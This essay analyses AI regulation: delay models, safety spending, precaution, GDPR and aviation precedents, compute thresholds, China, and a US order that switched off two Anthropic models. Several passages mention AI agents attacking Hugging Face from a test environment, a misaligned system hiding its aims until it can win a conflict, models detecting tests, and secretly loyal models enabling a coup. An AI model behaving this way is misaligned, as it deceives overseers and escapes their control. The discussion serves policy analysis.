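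| Yearly safety progress | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress favours launching early because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress also keeps the wait short because the work is soon done. A 3 per cent discount rate raises the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years when the risk is 20 per cent and progress is 10 per cent.

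Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To represent 40 years of remaining life, he assumes everyone has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year. Worldwide, that would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. Most people alive today are fairly young and would survive a delay of two or three years. Someone who is 85 might not, and Bostrom acknowledges that the best date differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay.

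He also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Before anyone has built a superintelligence, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself in a confined setting and use it to help with the work, so he expects a burst of progress at first and slower progress later. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then wait some months or a few years before releasing it. The plan assumes people can safely confine a finished superintelligence, but the far less capable agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in a test environment.

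Ordinary medicine, or narrow AI tools like the mammogram reader, could also lengthen lives. If they greatly reduced deaths from ageing, people could wait longer for superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment expected to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. It might then make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years, since most people now alive would still be there to benefit.

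### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for another paper. His result depends heavily on that restriction. Most parents want their children to outlive them, and many people without children would be horrified to learn that theirs was the last generation, even if it would live very comfortably. Some critics object to the exercise itself. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work, calls it abhorrent to argue for faster AI development in the present circumstances.

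The delay calculation can account for future people through the discount rate. At 2 per cent, a life that begins in 200 years counts for less than a fiftieth of one that begins now. Lowering the rate to 0.1 per cent leaves the loss from a one-year delay about the same but makes the loss from extinction 20 times larger. Cutting the risk by 0.02 percentage points is then more than enough to justify the delay.

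Jones's result seems to contradict this. If AI would make people richer but not longer-lived, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk. But if AI would also double life expectancy, caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk to about 91 per cent, because every later generation would also live longer and, in his model, the population would grow faster. In a simpler example without discounting, he shows that someone who wants to maximize total human welfare would accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan.

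The contradiction disappears once waiting is an option. Jones compares using AI now with never using it. Never using it would deprive countless generations of long lives, while a one-year delay would deprive only those who die during that year. So concern for future generations can be a strong argument both against a permanent ban on superintelligence and for a delay that makes it safer. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling.

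### Adopting slowly when mistakes are permanent

Waiting can also reveal whether the danger is real. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. In their model, society learns about the danger simply by watching. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely a disaster becomes.

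In their example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage in each would be between one and five times the sector's output. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

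Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that people should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, for two reasons. First, they assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-improving technology becomes more dangerous sooner. Second, when its benefits grow quickly, most of them lie in the distant future, so a short delay at the beginning loses only a small share of the total. In sectors where even a disaster would do less damage than the technology does good, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

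In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore the damage to others. A tax on its use could correct this if it varied by sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that a cruder rule would help, one that lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely but keeps it out of high-risk sectors until some later date. This rule resembles the EU's approach to high-risk uses.

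The model suits some dangers of AI better than others. Schools could discover over several years that chatbots make pupils learn less, and other schools could then hold back. But a decade without trouble is reassuring only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused trouble by then. A misaligned system that waited until it could win a conflict would look harmless in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast however few sectors adopt the technology. They suggest that experiments in a few sectors might make sense if people learn to use AI safely mainly by using it, which would weaken the case for going slowly.

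### How much safety is worth buying

Governments could also spend money to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its GDP in lost economic activity in 2020 in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those it infected. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than America's annual GDP per head.

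The right amount to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's central case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1 per cent, and even unlimited spending could remove only half of it. He assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of what can be removed. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. That is an enormous amount to spend on reducing the risk by a third of a percentage point, and it follows from the high value that governments already place on a life when they regulate road safety or air pollution.

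Nobody knows the true figures, so Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with different ones. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. In about a third of the runs it was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because money did little to reduce it. In 65 per cent of them it was at least 1 per cent of GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year for the United States. All these figures ignore future generations. When Jones added one future generation as large as the present population, the best amount in the central case rose to 29.5 per cent.

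These results shouldn't be used to set a budget, because they extrapolate a long way. They infer how people value their lives from decisions about small risks, such as whether to take a more dangerous job for higher pay, and apply that value to spending a sixth of the economy. Still, the results make it hard to dismiss a safety rule just because it would cost developers a few billion dollars, and the stronger objection to such a rule is that it wouldn't work.

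Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines how AI's customers would bear the burden of safety. In his model, a developer divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its models and researching safety. He uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed for 18 months. Under one policy, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then starts the original development schedule at a later date. Because its computing power has grown by then, it needs a smaller share for development and can keep more for safety.

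A version of this policy that puts all the spare computing power into safety reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, and all of the value over the first two. They can lose less if safety research is more productive. If it is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, the developer can keep both the risk and the delay within set limits by pausing for 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value.

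Almost everyone would give up an eighth of a service for five years to avoid a two-in-three chance of disaster. But the 75 per cent figure is a judgement by unusually worried people, and Gan emphasises that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides very little, staying within the same limit on risk could require years of delay.

### Precaution and its limits

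Some supporters of regulation think such calculations rely too heavily on guesswork. They appeal instead to the precautionary principle, which is best known from environmental law. Under its mild form, adopted at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to that. A stronger form requires anyone who wants to do something potentially harmful to prove first that it is safe.

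The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including the precautions themselves, because every course of action carries some risk. Applied to AI, the principle would stop a developer from releasing a superintelligence that might kill people and a government from delaying one that might cure them. In Sunstein's view, people think the principle gives clear advice only because they concentrate on some risks and overlook others. They notice vivid dangers and new technologies, but not the deaths that an unavailable medicine would have prevented.

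Sunstein nevertheless defends a limited kind of precaution. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) he discusses the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is absurd as a general guide to life, since it would stop anyone from crossing a road. But Sunstein thinks it can make sense when the worst outcome is catastrophic, nobody can say how likely it is, and avoiding it doesn't require an enormous sacrifice.

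Loss of control meets the condition about severity, but it is debatable whether it meets the one about probability. The surveyed researchers gave percentages without any record of past cases to base them on, and two informed people's estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred without either person making an obvious mistake.

Sunstein's limited principle supports outside testing, incident reports or a delay of a few months if they have a reasonable chance of working, because they would require little sacrifice compared with the harm they are meant to prevent. If Bostrom is even partly right about medicine, a permanent ban on superintelligence could deprive billions of people of many years of life, so it is unclear whether the principle supports one. The principle is also unclear when a precaution creates a catastrophic risk of its own. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require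 an apparatus of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, which is close to Altman's worry about trading liberty for safety.

### Why personal data needs a different calculation

Regulators can judge a rule on hidden airline commissions by comparing its costs and benefits, without using maximin. In the earlier example, an assistant's biased advice cost ten million travellers £5 each, or £50 million in all. Suppose a rule made the assistant show its commission, and each traveller spent ten seconds reading the notice. That would take about 28,000 hours in total, worth roughly £400,000 if people value their time at £15 an hour. Even if the notice prevented only a tenth of the loss, it would save £5 million. The rule would be worthwhile unless it cost the developer more than about £4.6 million to follow.

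Regulators can also check such a calculation afterwards. Commercial steering happens millions of times a day, so they could compare travellers who saw the notice with travellers who didn't and learn within months whether it worked. If it failed, as the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment largely did, they could try a ban on commissions instead. If a government regulates too little at first, its citizens lose some money, and it can correct the mistake the next year. It therefore has much less reason to act before it has evidence.

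The benefits are also more immediate, and they often depend on the same messages as the steering does. So rules on how a developer may use data will usually preserve more of the benefits than rules on whether it may hold the data.

But averages can mislead. A chatbot that gives good advice to 98 people and encourages two others to take drugs may look beneficial in total, but few people would accept that as a defence. Some data harms are permanent. A company can refund a £5 loss, but once strangers have copied a teenager's conversations about self-harm, no court can make them private again. The sale or leak of intimate records therefore deserves more caution than a slanted list of flights. The gravest uses of AI by developers, such as a coup carried out with secretly loyal models, belong in the same category as loss of control, because the people who would have to reverse the harm might no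 longer have the power to.

### How the public weighs it

Americans lean towards caution on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of US adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, published on 8 October 2026. In the poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

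People in both parties share this worry, but it isn't all about catastrophe. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that eight in ten also want the government to make protecting American workers a priority. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who was most afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could say that AI is developing too fast without having any opinion about superintelligence.

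Questions about importance also don't measure trade-offs, because a respondent can call human control, economic growth and innovation all extremely important without saying how much of one to give up for another. A survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025 came closer to measuring this. Sixty-four per cent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, and 5 per cent wanted the fast, lightly regulated development under way at the time. But the institute campaigns for a ban, and its question didn't mention what people might lose by waiting. Pollsters could test opinion more fairly by telling respondents that a year's delay might lead to the deaths of some sick people but might also prevent a disaster, and then asking how likely a disaster would have to be before they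 chose to wait.

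## Whether regulation would lower the risk and what it would cost

A delay is justified only if the rule that causes it makes AI safer, and nobody has regulated frontier models for long enough to find out whether such rules do. California's law and the EU's power to enforce its own are both less than a year old, so most of the evidence comes from other industries. Supporters of regulation often cite aircraft, while opponents cite nuclear power. The GDPR is the closest precedent for rules on personal data.

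### What the GDPR did to apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, more than a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2 per cent.

The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches, so the loss wasn't limited to apps with few users, which are the majority. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, the law would reduce the benefit users get from apps by 32 per cent. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, 85 per cent complained of administrative burdens. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to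 launch one they had already developed.

The headline estimates are probably too high. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store in the same period, and Apple's store had no comparable collapse although the same law applied to it. Janßen and colleagues thought the timing of Google's policy changes ruled them out as the cause. The survey suggests that the GDPR drove out some apps, but it can't show how many.

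The gain in privacy was modest. Apps asked for less personal data after 2018, though that trend had already begun. The economists Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a company that tracked customers across many travel websites, and found that after the law took effect it could observe about an eighth fewer people but could follow the rest for longer.

A data rule for AI assistants could easily repeat this pattern, because it would apply to thousands of small companies that build products on other developers' models. A law on frontier models would apply to perhaps a dozen developers, so the number of apps that vanished in 2018 is weak evidence of that law's cost.

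### Aircraft and reactors

Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that an airline passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Regulation was only one cause, since engines also improved and airlines lose customers after a crash. But regulators made many of the improvements compulsory, and investigators published what they learned from each crash so that every airline could use it. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official quoted by the Associated Press, suggested judging AI by the same standard: "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures."

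Aviation's regulatory methods would only partly transfer to AI. Regulators could learn from crashes that killed hundreds of people and make later aircraft safer, but people couldn't correct their mistakes after permanently losing control of AI. Aviation regulators also had more time, since certifying a new type of airliner typically takes five to nine years, while AI developers release several models a year.

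Aviation regulation has also failed. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max, and Boeing played down a new flight-control system that could force the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator that depended on developers' staff for its expertise could also miss dangers that developers played down.

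Opponents of regulation cite nuclear power as a warning that overcautious rules can kill people too. According to Our World in Data, nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, counting deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, while coal has caused about 25. Yet American regulators authorised no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. After Fukushima, Germany began closing its reactors and burned more coal instead. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

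Regulation was only one reason for the decline in American reactor construction. Utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. France built more than 50 reactors to a few standard designs and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. American builders often had to change their plans halfway through construction to meet new requirements, so part of the lesson is that unpredictable rules are expensive.

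The warning from nuclear power also applies more to long bans on AI than to short delays. When a country closes a reactor, pollution from the coal plant that replaces it may start killing people the same year. When a regulator holds back a new AI model for a month, customers keep using the old one. But during a ban lasting decades, people could die of diseases that better AI would have cured. In both cases, officials have a reason to be too cautious, since the public will blame them for a disaster but not for a cure that never appeared.

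### Rules that protect the largest companies

Many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. A rule that cost every developer £20 million a year would take 0.2 per cent of revenue from a company with £10 billion in revenue, but 20 per cent from one with £100 million. Reliable figures for AI are scarce. In 2021 the European Commission forecast that its AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification. The Commission had proposed the law itself, and its forecast didn't cover frontier models.

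The GDPR shows how such costs can help large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent in the week after the law took effect. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, so concentration in that market rose by 17 per cent. Websites' use of suppliers had recovered by the end of the year.

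Some critics think this is what the leading AI developers want. In AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke asks what the companies could gain by warning about their own products, under a headline that accuses them of trying to shape how AI is controlled. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and he doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

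Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to Amodei's proposal that the US government let leading developers coordinate without breaking antitrust law. He wrote that rules for such an important technology can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Associated Press.

The history of American airlines supports Gomez, but not a general case against safety rules. Until 1978 a federal board decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled services and approved none. Congress then abolished these controls but kept the FAA's safety rules. Fares fell, and flying kept getting safer. Compulsory testing of AI doesn't require competitors to agree on anything, but an agreement among developers to limit their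 output would resemble the old route controls. It would therefore need a government to set the limits and outsiders to watch how the companies used it.

It also matters which companies a rule covers. In October David Sacks criticized Anthropic's draft bill, which would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover much smaller start-ups.

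A rough calculation suggests he has a point. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that. Legislators could exempt companies below a certain revenue, as California does for its heaviest duties, but that would also exempt a small developer that had built something dangerous.

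### Thresholds and tests that stop working

Computing thresholds can also miss frontier models. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. He also said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

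California's law uses the 10²⁶ threshold, which Anthropic supported at the time as a starting point. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks it trains its models more efficiently. That counts against the idea that Anthropic chose the number purely to burden others. But lowering the threshold helps only temporarily. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, dividing the threshold by ten offsets about two years of progress.

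Some people in the industry would rather measure the models themselves. In November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits based partly on "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is often expressed as perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

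Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that developers measure loss before post-training, so it doesn't reflect the skill at hacking or planning that a model acquires afterwards.

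Regulators could test for dangerous abilities directly, if the tests were good enough. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told reporters that regulation will have less force without "scientifically valid" ways of measuring models. Testing is also difficult when a system can detect the test, as has happened in the car industry. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

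Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and the EU later made road tests compulsory. AI regulators could similarly require developers to monitor models in ordinary use. This would catch a model that lies to customers every day, but not one that waits for a single opportunity.

Even a poor test can justify a short delay. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, a month's delay has to lower it by only about 0.03 percentage points to break even, which a test would do by preventing one in every 330 of the disasters that would otherwise happen. The calculation fails if passing the test makes people careless, since a developer that trusted a bad test might give a dangerous model more freedom than it would have given an untested one.

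### Competition and agreement with China

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that US limits on releasing models could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead American developers are and how much a given rule would slow them.

In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numbers that make up the model. The estimate covers only hacking ability in released models, and the gap may be different for other abilities or for unreleased models.

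If the American lead is 6.5 months and Chinese developers keep working at full speed, the lead would last almost three years under rules that slowed American developers by a fifth, and 13 months under rules that halved their speed. A month of testing before each release reduces the lead less than either, because researchers can work on the next model in the meantime. If Chinese developers learn from American models, slowing American developers will also slow the Chinese ones.

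China regulates its AI developers too. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the government. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. A national standard from 2024 lists 31 risks and calls for tests with at least 2,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of which the model must answer acceptably. So Chinese developers have come within months of the frontier under something close to licensing. But the tests are mostly about forbidden or harmful content, so they do little to prevent loss of control. A government framework from September 2025 discusses that danger, but it isn't binding.

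American rules would have limited reach if China didn't adopt similar ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. If the United States withholds a model because of its hacking ability, a comparable Chinese one may be free to download six months later. The delay could still give companies time to fix their software.

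Amodei has described several levels of possible agreement with China, which the Associated Press lists in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, and a broad slowdown or pause would be hardest. The order makes sense because a government would gain little from cheating on a weapons ban but might gain a decisive lead by cheating on a pause.

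Amodei compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with its deterrent. He thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the coordination needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" at present. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Irish Times, argues for a kind of disarmament treaty between the United States and China but predicts that the attempt to regulate AI will fail.

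Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log how it uses its chips and publish the totals, as an equivalent to the American and Soviet satellites that could count missile silos. In their example, a company uses 66 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable if it isn't slowing down, and 20 per cent if it is. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

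Anthropic's disclosure makes this kind of verification harder. The day after the announcement, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong that it was bad news for agreements that depend on watching large data centres. If developers can train frontier models with less computing power, a hidden project needs fewer chips. Another commenter replied that the most capable models probably needed more than 10²⁶ operations. Both may be right, in which case inspectors could verify a slowdown now but would find it harder every year.

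### How the government switched off two models

The danger that governments will abuse their power over AI is now a practical concern in the United States. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release. The order states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

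Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

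Export rules let the department impose a licence requirement by letter, without consulting the public. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible for a model's weights, because they are technology that someone could send abroad. It is much less clear that a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server has received an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover remote access to controlled technology, because the existing rules had not traditionally done so.

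The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the partner had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

The government's motives were open to suspicion because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Yann LeCun instead blamed Amodei for what he called "ridiculous fear mongering", in a post quoted in Just Security's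 *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

The government let Anthropic restore the models on 1 July. By then OpenAI had agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. The administration cleared the model for a wide launch on 8 July. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The public still doesn't know which models the system covers, who has access to the framework or whether developers may share their models with other governments. Conner gave his reasoning in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He argued that no single step amounted to licensing, but that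 a company that has watched the government switch off a competitor's model can't treat the next request as optional. He imagined officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats.

Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but the free-market R Street Institute also described the June order as compulsory preclearance with even less process than the voluntary scheme. Conner and R Street agree that officials used a great deal of power with few rules.

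This is a strong argument against giving officials vague powers over AI, but a weak one against legislation, because the government acted without a new law. Conner and Rozenshtein both want Congress to set standards and a process for such orders. A court hearing companies' appeals would have to act quickly, because an ordinary lawsuit takes much longer than the 19 days that Anthropic's models were unavailable. But judges might uphold an abusive order more readily if Congress had clearly authorised orders of this kind.

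The June order probably did not make anyone safer. Epoch AI reported in October that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Fable 5 launched. Surveys of individuals would miss many attacks on companies, but they show no sign of a large rise in harm after the model returned.

### What each remedy needs in order to work

The main remedies rely on different conditions, and they fail in different ways when those conditions are missing.

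| Remedy | What it needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Honest reports that outsiders can check | The public is falsely reassured |
| Audits | Valid tests and enough access | A dangerous model gets a certificate |
| Liability | A solvent defendant and harm that victims can trace | Developers ignore the largest risks |
| Licensing | Valid tests and impartial officials | Officials block safe models or favour their friends |
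| A ban on superintelligence | Verification abroad | Some countries stop while others continue |

Disclosure can be incomplete even when a company gives outside evaluators access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but the removal means readers have to take METR's word for much of its assessment. Government auditors could see the full evidence and keep it secret, though the public would then have to trust the government.

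Liability can make developers less honest about incidents, because their reports may give evidence to people who want to sue them. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976 NASA has collected more than two million confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others, and the FAA normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. An AI law could similarly keep prompt reports from being used in court while still letting victims sue over the harm itself.

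Nuclear law has one way to cover damage that exceeds a company's wealth. American reactor operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide about $16 billion. AI developers could do the same, and each would then have a reason to watch the others' precautions, because it would help pay for their accidents. But the Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion, and no fund could compensate people for a permanent loss of control over AI.

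Of all the remedies, a ban is the hardest to make work and could fail the most dangerously. If it stopped only the countries and companies that took the danger seriously, someone who didn't would build the first superintelligence. An international ban that inspectors could enforce would avoid this problem, and would do more than any other remedy to prevent a disaster that tests can't predict.

Some useful rules need much less than any of these. An inspector can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet without knowing anything about the model's goals, and such a check before the tests would probably have prevented the incidents at Anthropic. It would protect less well against a system that could break out of a properly sealed environment.

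Hidden commissions are also fairly easy to check for. An auditor with access to the travel assistant could submit the same request twice, once with the real commissions and once with all of them set to zero. If the recommended flight changed, the auditor would have found the bias without understanding how the model works.
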